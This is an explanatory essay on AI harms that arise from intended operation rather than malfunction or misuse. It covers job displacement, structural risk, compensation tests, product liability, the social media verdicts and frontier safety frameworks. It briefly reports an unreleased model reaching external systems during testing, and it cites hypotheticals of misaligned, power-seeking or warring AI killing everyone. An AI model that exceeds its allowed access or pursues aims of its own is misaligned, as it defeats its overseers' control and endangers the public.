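# Harms from AI working as intended versus harms from malfunction

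## What does it mean for AI to do harm while working as intended?

Harm from intended operation occurs when an AI system causes harm while doing what its developer (the organisation that built it) and its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) meant it to do, and nobody is misusing it. Harm from malfunction occurs when the system fails to do what its developer or deployer meant it to do, whether through error, unreliability or misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Harm from misuse occurs when somebody uses the system for a harmful end against its developer's wishes. Older technologies have also done harm by working as intended. Shipping containers moved cargo as cheaply as their promoters had hoped, and dockers lost work as a result.

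In a hypothetical case, an online retailer buys a customer-service system that reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. In its first month, the system misreads an order and refunds a customer $900 for a $90 kettle, which is a malfunction. A fraudster then discovers that the system accepts photographs doctored to show damage, and collects refunds on goods that arrived intact. This is misuse, but also partly malfunction, since a more robust system would have detected the doctored photographs. The system handles everything else so well that the retailer closes its call centre and dismisses 400 clerks, a harm that results from the system working as intended.

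The dismissals don't result from a bug. Each repair the developer makes reduces losses from wrong refunds and fraud, and also makes the clerks easier to do without. The scale is realistic. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the software company Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI.

Writers on AI risk have gradually begun to include harms from AI that works as intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists systemic risks, which arise from wide deployment across society and the economy, alongside misuse and malfunctions, and warns that a risk may belong to several of these categories.

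### Whose intention counts

Whether an AI system is working as intended depends on whose intent is meant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines both misuse and misalignment relative to the developer's intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm that the developer did not want; in misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes such harm. This standard suits a company deciding what to do about its own models, but deployers, users and the public also have intentions, and these often conflict.

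Suppose a retailer sets its AI system to offer a voucher before mentioning the cash refund the customer is entitled to. The system does what the retailer wants but serves the customer badly. If the developer's terms of sale forbid the practice, the retailer is misusing the product. If the terms allow it, the harm comes from the system working as intended. The customer loses the same amount of money either way, so the classification depends on what the developer and retailer agreed, not on the size of the harm.

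A developer's wishes can also conflict with the public's, with fatal results. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned that brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

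The brake therefore did nothing, as its developer intended, but the car did not work as intended, because Uber never meant it to hit anyone. People crossing the road had not agreed to either arrangement. It makes most sense to judge a system at the level where it affects other people, which here is the car rather than the brake. On that reading, the crash was a malfunction that a deliberate choice had made likely.

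Defining "intended" by what the developer and deployer together wanted is practical because specifications, contracts and sales material show what that was. This standard leaves out what the public wanted, so "it worked as intended" only describes the system and doesn't defend the people who built or bought it.

### How the harm relates to the purpose

Sometimes an AI system is meant to cause harm. A guided weapon that kills the person its operator selected has worked as intended, and its developer sold it for that purpose.

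The harm to the clerks is inseparable from the retailer's gain. The retailer does not want anybody to be unemployed, but it wants to stop paying for their labour, which means no longer employing them. The harm may instead be a side effect that accompanies the gain but is not part of it. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the example of fossil fuels, which change the climate even though they burn as intended and no single actor deliberately misuses them.

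One way to tell whether a harm is a side effect is to ask whether the benefit would remain without it. A power station that captured all its carbon would still make electricity, so its emissions are a side effect. A retailer that kept its 400 clerks on full pay would have saved nothing, so their lost wages are part of the gain itself. Engineers can work on side effects, at least in principle. When the loss and the gain are the same transaction, the choices are to forgo the gain, accept the loss, or redistribute some of the money afterwards.

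Real cases mix harms that are side effects with harms that are part of the intended result. When a dismissed clerk loses a wage and falls ill from worry, the lost wage is part of the intended result and the illness is a side effect. Shah and colleagues list AI companions and AI-generated entertainment that may distract people from more genuine relationships and pursuits. A customer's loneliness is probably a side effect if the company charges a flat fee, but if it earns money for each hour of attention, the time the customer would have spent with friends is close to being what it sells.

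Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs a novel compound on request, and the compound has unexpectedly destructive properties. They class this as a mistake because the system did not know about the danger. It could equally be called intended operation with an unforeseen side effect, since the system delivered the compound its users had asked for. The boundary is unclear because it depends on how much of "and make it safe" one reads into the original request.

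### The last step in a causal chain

By 2019, discussions of AI risk usually divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division draws attention only to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer. A technology can change people's incentives and surroundings in ways that lead them to make riskier choices without malice or carelessness. This kind of risk is called structural risk.

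Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example. European armies depended on railways that ran on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. A government that hesitated risked having its army in barracks while its neighbour's travelled to the frontier. On one prominent interpretation, this pressure helped turn largely defensive decisions, made under uncertainty, into a general war. The trains ran properly and carried troops, as the general staffs intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is stronger evidence that a technology working as intended can contribute to a war than that the railways did so in this case.

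Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a possible case in which AI improves data processing enough for one nuclear power to find another's hidden submarines and missiles. The second country, afraid of losing its ability to strike back, would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis. The fighting itself need not involve AI. They leave open how plausible this is.

The structural view differs from the others in whether changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the risk. Stopping a fraudster or making a careless engineer more patient would reduce it a good deal, but in a structural case the risk would stay roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

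The clerks' case passes this test only if the retailer could not save their jobs by declining to automate. If it keeps them on out of loyalty while five rivals automate and cut their prices, its customers will leave, and the clerks will lose their jobs a year or two later, along with everyone else in the firm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do list labour displacement among AI's possible structural effects. If the retailer has a monopoly, its restraint alone would save all 400 jobs, so the harm is no longer structural, but it still comes from intended operation because the system works exactly as before. The Uber crash shows the opposite combination, a malfunction with structural causes in career and market pressures. Structural harm and harm from intended operation overlap a great deal, but anyone who treats them as synonyms will miscount the harms of each kind.

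Later writers developed the idea of structural risk in different ways. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, made the counterfactual part of their definition. They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, treats accidents and misuse as products of a larger social and technical system whose feedback loops make matters worse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats "structural" as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

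The post's author later went further, writing in the comments that the term mostly adds a confusing abstraction, and that it is enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. This view has some merit. The counterfactual also requires a judgement about what the rivals would have done, which nobody can observe.

### Whether a foreseen harm can be an accident

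David Krueger, an AI researcher, criticized the same division for how it assigns blame. Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, is about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and disregard the harm to others, as he would expect with any unregulated technology that does great harm to third parties. He argued that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better. Calling it misuse, he argued, suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are simply selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

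Several alignment researchers disputed Krueger's reading of the word "accident". John Wentworth replied that the word usually suggests to him a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how industrial accidents tend to happen. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounded more like a claim that no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that "accident" leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution.

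Steven Byrnes wanted to distinguish an AI system that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. He found that newcomers persistently assume that talk of extinction must be about someone who wants it. Krueger replied that, in the supposedly unwanted case, "a known side-effect is not an accident."

Byrnes then gave an example that is neither an accident nor misuse by his definitions. Two countries at war each rely on artificial general intelligence, a system that roughly matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. The generals on each side want to win even if it means killing enemies and bystanders. Both systems pursue victory as instructed, and together they kill everyone. Byrnes agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse are a bad dichotomy for risks of this size.

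Byrnes defended another distinction, which he called "pretty solid", between systems that do what their designers specifically intended and systems that do what their designers never wanted. Krueger doubted that too. No designer in the war example would have intended extinction, and he suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications. Byrnes considers such puzzles edge cases because the danger that concerns him most, an AI system that seeks power and kills everyone, is clearly unintended. Their real disagreement is about which kind of catastrophe is more likely, and changing the terminology won't resolve it. Krueger later added that he objected to pairing the two terms more than to either term.

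Separating what a system was for from what the people behind it knew resolves part of the disagreement. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses legal categories to rank what people knew, from highest to lowest: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (one nobody could have expected the person to know about). The retailer's managers fall under oblique intent, since they knew when they signed the contract that the clerks would lose their jobs. Dismissing staff is generally lawful, so this does not make the managers wrongdoers, but they cannot use surprise as an excuse.

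### Losses that travel through prices

Businesses routinely and knowingly impose losses on others. A baker who opens across the street from another baker knows whose customers she will take. Economists call the older baker's loss a pecuniary externality, a loss imposed on others only through changed prices or wages. Factory smoke is different because it dirties the neighbours' washing regardless of prices, and what it spoils is destroyed rather than transferred to someone else. When the price of bread falls, buyers keep the money that sellers lose on each loaf. Similarly, when 400 dismissed clerks look for similar work and push down clerks' wages across the city, employers save every dollar that other clerks lose.

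Standard production theory makes the cancellation exact, given its assumptions. Let output be *F*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is capital and *L* is all labour, human and machine together. Assume constant returns to scale and competitive markets, so that each factor earns its marginal product. Payments to labour and capital then use up the whole output:

*L*·*F*<sub>L</sub> + *K*·*F*<sub>K</sub> = *F*

Now add a little machine labour. Differentiating both sides with respect to *L* and cancelling the common term leaves:

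*L*·*F*<sub>LL</sub> + *K*·*F*<sub>KL</sub> = 0

The first term is the fall in the wage multiplied by the total labour paid at that wage. The second is the rise in the return to capital. They sum to zero, so the change in wages by itself moves income from workers to owners of capital without reducing total income.

Economists often use the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, to judge whether a change with winners and losers is an improvement. A change passes if the winners gain enough to repay the losers in full and still come out ahead. Feldman stresses in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that the repayment is theoretically possible but need not happen. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. He wrote that it was "a political question" whether the landowners should actually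 receive anything.

In a hypothetical example, the retailer's clerks cost it $12 million a year, or $60 million over five years, and the system costs $10 million over the same period. The retailer and its customers, who share the saving through lower prices, gain $50 million. The clerks lose $60 million in pay but earn $40 million in other jobs, leaving them $20 million worse off, or $50,000 each. The retailer and its customers could compensate the clerks in full and still gain $30 million, so the change passes the test even though nobody compensates the clerks.

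Many economists see no market failure in this. They say a market fails when it misses an arrangement that would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Here the clerks' labour has moved to other uses, total output has grown, and stopping the change would cost the retailer and its customers more than it saved the clerks. There is also a practical objection to treating such losses as wrongs. If every business had to answer for them, an established baker could stop a new one from opening. In a model by Asriyan (2026), automating junior work shifts earnings to later in life, fewer people enter careers that reward experience, and workers can end up worse off. The transition is still efficient in the economists' sense, because any policy that prevented it would hurt somebody, such as senior staff who now earn more and were not poorly paid as juniors.

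The verdict depends on assumptions that may be false, such as the $40 million in the retailer's case. If the clerks had found no other work, they would have lost $60 million against a gain of $50 million, and the change would have failed the test (leaving aside any value in their free time). The retailer would still have bought the system, because its gain is the same in both cases.

Two recent lines of research find a market failure in automation. One, *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022), starts from the fact that displaced workers find new jobs slowly and cannot borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime. Firms ignore that automating cuts these workers' income when they are least able to borrow. In the model, firms therefore automate too quickly, even by the standards of a government that puts no value on equality, and the best policy for slowing automation raises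 welfare by 4%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas look at customers instead of credit. In their illustrative example, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, AI does the task for $30, so the firm saves $70. The displaced worker makes up 30% of the lost income elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on the sector's products, so each automated task removes $35 from the sector's sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates loses $3.50 of this and its rivals lose $31.50. Each further task is harder to automate, so firms eventually stop, but with these figures they automate nearly twice as much as would maximise their joint profits, and owners lose along with workers. A monopolist would lose the whole $35 and so would automate less. This is theory, with no estimate of how large the effect is in any actual industry. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the sector's goods, though Hemenway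 Falk and Tsoukalas report that the excess automation persists when they relax that assumption.

The clerks may have a complaint even if both models are wrong. The test adds up dollars, but a dollar probably matters more to a dismissed clerk than to a shopper who saves a little on a kettle. The test also has a logical flaw, which Feldman says Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941. A change and its exact reversal can both pass if the mix of goods shifts along the way. This hardly matters for one retailer, but it matters more for automation across an economy, where relative prices could change a lot.

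Mostly, though, the complaint doesn't depend on economics. The winners could have fully compensated the clerks and still come out $30 million ahead, but they didn't. How much this matters depends on who lost. Few people feel sorry for the landowners of 1846, who were rich and had been protected by a tariff, but a clerk earning $30,000 a year is in a different position. It is also unclear who owes her the money. The retailer can fairly say that its rivals would have ended her job anyway. If so, she has a better claim against the government, which sets the rules under which they all compete.

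## How do engineering, medicine and product law treat harm without malfunction?

Long before AI, engineers, drug regulators and courts dealt with products that hurt people without malfunctioning. They developed ways to find such harms, weigh them and make someone pay for them, but none of these methods was designed for harms such as a call-centre clerk losing a job to AI.

### Accidents in which no part fails

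Safety engineers used to look mainly for broken parts. If a valve stuck, they fitted a better one or added a second. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and pioneer of system safety, argues that this approach stopped being enough once software controlled the machinery. Software does not wear out, but it follows its instructions even when they are wrong for the situation. Leveson sees an accident as a loss of control over a whole system, which includes operators, managers and regulators as well as hardware and code, so an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification.

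One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The craft sent no data during its descent, so investigators could only identify the most probable cause. Each of its three legs carried a sensor that signalled contact with the ground, at which point the software was to cut the engines. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt produced a brief false signal, which was normal for that design. The software stored the signal as a touchdown. At 40 metres it began to act on touchdown data, found the stored signal and shut the engines down. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second, and Martian gravity did the rest:

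√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The craft was built to land at 2.4. The legs, sensors and software all behaved as specified. The jolt was not in the software requirements, so the programmers did not guard against it.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains Leveson's diagnosis of such cases. Any controller, human or automatic, relies on a model of the thing it controls, and accidents often happen when the model no longer matches that thing. The lander's software registered a landing on Mars while the craft was still in the air, so it shut off the engines, which would have been correct on the ground. The remedy is to identify the states the system must never enter, such as having the engines off above a certain height, and to design constraints that prevent them. Some constraints are technical, and others are rules, training or regulation.

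Like the Uber car, the lander as a whole still malfunctioned, because NASA meant it to land. So an accident without a failed part is usually not harm from intended operation. Leveson's method could cover such harm too, because she lets the people with a stake in a system decide which losses count. A retailer could include the loss of its clerks' livelihoods, though in practice the organisation that pays for the analysis decides what to include.

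Carmakers have separate standards for broken parts and inadequate designs. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers functional safety, defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by gaps in the specification or limits in performance. If a corroded cable stops a car's automatic emergency braking from engaging, the problem falls under ISO 26262. If every component works but the radar mistakes a metal sign on a bridge for a stopped lorry, and the car brakes hard on a motorway, the problem falls under ISO 21448.

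A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows why carmakers needed the newer standard, ISO 21448. Joshua Brown was using his Tesla's Autopilot when a lorry crossed the highway in front of him, and the car did not brake. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. As Dobbe recounts, federal investigators found that the system "was not designed to, and could not," identify the crossing lorry, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. ISO 21448 calls for developers to search for such situations before release, including foreseeable misuse by drivers.

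Both standards define harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. A driverless lorry that never hits anything therefore satisfies them, and the analysis doesn't count the lost job of the driver it replaced.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that AI safety has repeated the old mistake of treating reliability as safety. He was responding to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which defined a safe system largely by its avoidance of harmful outputs. Reliability is a property of a component, so researchers can test a model for it in isolation, but safety depends on who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards. Dobbe's examples are facial recognition and aviation weather forecasts. Facial recognition keeps getting more accurate, which makes it a better tool for someone who wants to marginalise a group. Weather forecasts are sometimes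 wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

The facial recognition example involves malicious users, so it is misuse unless the developer built the system for that purpose. The distinction still holds, since a more reliable refund system would not help the retailer's clerks. Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms is harder to accept. A model that readily explains how to make a pathogen, or that pursues aims of its own, is dangerous in almost any setting, and tests of the model alone can reveal that. His criticism also applies more to the report's mostly technical remedies than to its list of risks, which included labour markets and market concentration.

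### Side effects at the right dose

Medicine has the most settled vocabulary for harm from products that work. Since 1972 the World Health Organization has defined an adverse drug reaction as a harmful and unintended response at doses normally used in people, which excludes overdoses. The blood thinner warfarin prevents strokes by making blood clot less easily, but this can also turn a bad fall into a fatal brain haemorrhage. The benefit and the harm come from the same chemical action, just as the retailer's saving and the clerks' lost wages come from the same transaction.

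Harmful reactions to correctly used drugs are common. In 1998 Jason Lazarou and colleagues at the University of Toronto pooled 39 studies of American hospital patients, excluding overdoses and errors in giving the drugs. They estimated that these reactions killed about 106,000 patients in 1994. Critics thought the figure was too high, but even a fraction of it would mean many deaths from drugs that did not malfunction.

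Regulators approve a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, even if it isn't harmless. Chemotherapy that makes patients vomit and weakens their immune systems is acceptable for treating a deadly cancer, but would not be for hay fever.

Drug regulators also keep monitoring drugs after approval, because trials are too small to catch rare side effects. If a side effect affects each patient with probability *p*, a trial of *n* patients will see no cases with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only side effects more common than about one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could suffer a harm that never appeared in the trial.

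Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of about 2,600 patients found roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking it as among those on a placebo. By then tens of millions of people had used Vioxx, and it was still as effective at relieving pain as when it went on sale.

Monitoring after release would suit AI systems well, since many of their effects appear only when large numbers of people use them. Weighing benefit against risk is harder to apply to AI. A patient on warfarin takes the risk, gets the benefit and can refuse the prescription, whereas the retailer benefits from its AI system while the clerks bear the loss and have no say. Drug regulators have never had to settle that kind of conflict, because they don't count losses to rival treatments. For example, no regulator listed surgeons' lost work as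 a side effect when acid-suppressing pills, and later antibiotics, replaced most stomach ulcer surgery.

### Products that injure as designed

American courts generally recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. The other two can occur in a product made exactly as intended. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning defect if it comes without a warning of a danger that users could not be expected to know about.

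Many courts judge designs by a risk-utility test, which compares the cost of a safer design with the injuries it would prevent. Suppose a company sells a million power saws without a guard that would cost $10 each. The guards would prevent 40 injuries costing $500,000 apiece. Spending $10 million would avoid $20 million of harm, so the design is defective, although every saw cuts exactly as intended. If the guard cost $30, the saw would pass and the same 40 carpenters would probably lose their cases. (A full comparison would also include any loss of usefulness, since a guard that makes a saw clumsy has a cost too.)

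Cigarettes are a hard case for this test. In ordinary use they kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them, and nobody has designed one that is both safe and recognisably a cigarette. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, said that good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous just because smoking may harm people. For decades, smokers who sued almost always lost. The companies proved more vulnerable to claims that they had deceived the public, and their position weakened in the 1990s, when internal documents showed how much they had known and concealed about cancer and nicotine. In 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle claims that included the cost of treating sick smokers.

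### The social media trials

The same question now arises for software. By July 2026, Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026) counted more than 3,000 individual complaints that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had made their products addictive to minors. The complaints concern features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, rather than bugs, and these features kept people watching as the companies had hoped.

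On 25 March 2026, ten of twelve jurors in a Los Angeles test case held Meta and YouTube liable for negligence. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the jurors had instructions to ignore the content she saw, because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields companies from liability for their users' posts. The jurors found that the companies knew, or should have known, that the platforms' design or operation was dangerous to minors, had not warned of it adequately, and had contributed substantially to her harm. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and a further $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%.

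Meta had blamed the plaintiff's turbulent home life, and YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. Neither argument was decisive, because her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, even if other causes contributed. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

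A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the same week, but on the narrower question of whether it had misled people, which was also the offence in the tobacco cases. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that the jurors had to count the minors who used the platforms because nobody had properly informed those minors of the risks. The jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

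Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, considered the design itself in the second phase. In August he declared the platforms a public nuisance, meaning an activity that injures the health, safety or welfare of a community, because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that hurt teenagers. This is very close to a legal finding of harm from intended operation. An internal Meta presentation from 2020 showed arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. Another, from 2022, reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed signs of problematic use. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, and that this included adults whose interest was little girls. Those adults were misusing Instagram, but the recommendation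 software was working normally.

Meta had compared its platforms to a factory, and Biedscheid used the comparison against it by treating the harm as the factory's emissions. He ruled that other companies' emissions were no defence. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that he ordered Meta to pay $567 million, limit minors to 90 hours a month and hide their "like" counts by default. But he did take competitors into account when setting the remedy, and left autoplay, endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations alone because competitors use them too and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. A court with one defendant can assign blame for an industry's practice, but it is badly placed to end that practice. Meta said it would appeal.

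Other cases ended in settlements before a verdict. Four companies paid a Kentucky school district about $27 million, 8% more than its annual budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. In August, a week into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, roughly a month of its revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. It also accepted design changes, including a hard cap on children's daily use and no push notifications during school hours (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta and then Snap settled during jury selection for a second Los Angeles test trial, which never went ahead, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

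Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects, which strips Section 230 of its force without a vote in Congress. It also argues that the science of addiction behind the verdicts is wrong. The first objection has some force, since an endless feed of dull videos would not keep anyone watching. Biedscheid answered that the state's claim concerned features rather than posts, though higher courts may disagree. On the science, the psychologist Sonia Livingstone told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for any single feature is weaker than the evidence for the features in combination. That makes it hard for a court to know which feature to ban.

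### Losing a living to a better product

The people and governments that recovered money in these cases could point to an injury or to the public cost of treating one. Someone who loses a living to a better product generally has no such claim. This rule goes back at least to 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester lost a suit against a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. One judge compared them to a miller whose neighbour builds a second mill. The miller may be poorer for it but has suffered no legal wrong.

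Modern courts reason similarly. In 1977 the US Supreme Court refused antitrust damages to bowling-alley operators who complained that a takeover had kept competing alleys open. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, extends strict liability to software, including AI. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data, but according to its preamble, purely economic loss should not by itself trigger liability.

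The practical case for tolerating pecuniary externalities also supports this rule. The rule has exceptions for competitors who lie, steal trade secrets or abuse a monopoly, but the retailer has done none of these things.

The legal result can still look arbitrary. Suppose a teenager becomes depressed after years of scrolling a social media feed, and a retail clerk becomes equally depressed after an AI system takes over her job. Both systems worked as intended. The teenager can ask a jury for damages, but the clerk has a case only if the retailer broke her contract or employment law when it dismissed her.

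## Do today's AI safety frameworks cover these harms?

The courts offer the clerk very little. But AI companies and governments have been writing rules for dangerous AI since 2023, and these could in principle cover losses that liability law does not. Most large developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests its strongest models for and what it does when it finds them. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

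Two further documents cover more than one company. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

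One test of these documents is whether they would cover a hypothetical model that makes no errors, helps no criminals and has no aims of its own, but that customers use to replace a million workers.

| Document | What harm counts | What triggers action | Would the flawless model trigger anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Not for the job losses |
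| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | Catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, or very fast automated research | A model reaches a capability threshold in one of these areas | Not for the job losses |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, accelerated AI research or loss of control | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Not for the job losses |
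| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Large-scale harm from the most capable models to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | The developer identifies a systemic risk and finds it unacceptable | Possibly, if the developer treats the job losses as a systemic risk |
| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | No definition; the examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and hacking by models | The company's controls or its auditors find a problem | No |

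### Why a $500 billion loss might not count

OpenAI's framework seems at first to cover job losses, because its definition of severe harm includes "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" as well as loss of life (quoted in Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*).

A million lost jobs might not add up to $200 billion in losses. The retailer's clerks each lost $50,000 after counting their earnings in other jobs, so a million workers losing as much would lose $50 billion. Real losses can be larger. In 2011 the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated what American men lost over the two decades after a mass layoff ended a steady job. The loss equaled 1.4 years of their old pay if unemployment was low at the time, and 2.8 years if it was high. For a million workers on $50,000 a year, that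 comes to $70 billion when unemployment is low and $140 billion when it is high. Reaching $200 billion would take nearly three million layoffs when unemployment is low, or about 1.4 million when it is high.

This calculation includes what workers lose but not what anyone gains. An economist who subtracted the savings of employers and customers, as the compensation test does, might find no damage. The definition doesn't specify which method OpenAI would use, but it best fits events like a cyberattack on a power grid, where most of what is lost doesn't go to anyone else.

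The dollar figure probably matters less than OpenAI's other conditions. For OpenAI to prioritize testing for a danger, it must also be plausible, measurable, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Displacement is plausible, and OpenAI already measures something close to it with GDPval, a test it published in 2025 that compares the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations. But layoffs are much older than AI, they usually build up over months or years, and money can repair much of the damage. A wave of layoffs that cost workers $500 billion could therefore fail the last condition because it came slowly and a government could, in theory, repay the workers.

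These conditions may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also tightened network access, permissions and sandboxing (the isolation of models from other systems) across its research systems, and paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. These measures help contain a misbehaving model but would not affect job losses caused by a model that works as intended.

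### The one occupation that companies watch

All three companies do look for one kind of labour replacement, the replacement of their own researchers. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement covers a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind has a level for a model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. This last level is close to how an economist would describe the point at which a machine displaces a worker.

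The companies chose these thresholds because automated research could advance AI faster than anyone can keep it safe, not because researchers might lose their jobs. A model that put a million accountants out of work would not cross a threshold for that reason. It might well cross one anyway, since a model that good at accountancy may also be good at AI research. But the company would then respond with measures such as tighter security against theft of the model, which would not restore the accountants' jobs.

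Google DeepMind's framework also covers models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, which is closer to the social media cases. But it classifies manipulation as misuse and focuses on harm on a severe scale, so it is a poor fit for a companion app that keeps a lonely customer talking until three in the morning, as its developer hoped.

### Three priorities out of 24 categories

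Coggins and colleagues tried to measure how much OpenAI's framework leaves out by comparing it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks that researchers collected from academic papers and reports and sorted into 24 categories. OpenAI gives three dangers priority for testing: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The first two fall into the same category, and the third falls into two others, governance failure and dangerous capabilities. The remaining 21 categories have no priority. The framework calls for some research on three of them, including AI systems that pursue their own goals, and for nothing on the other 18.

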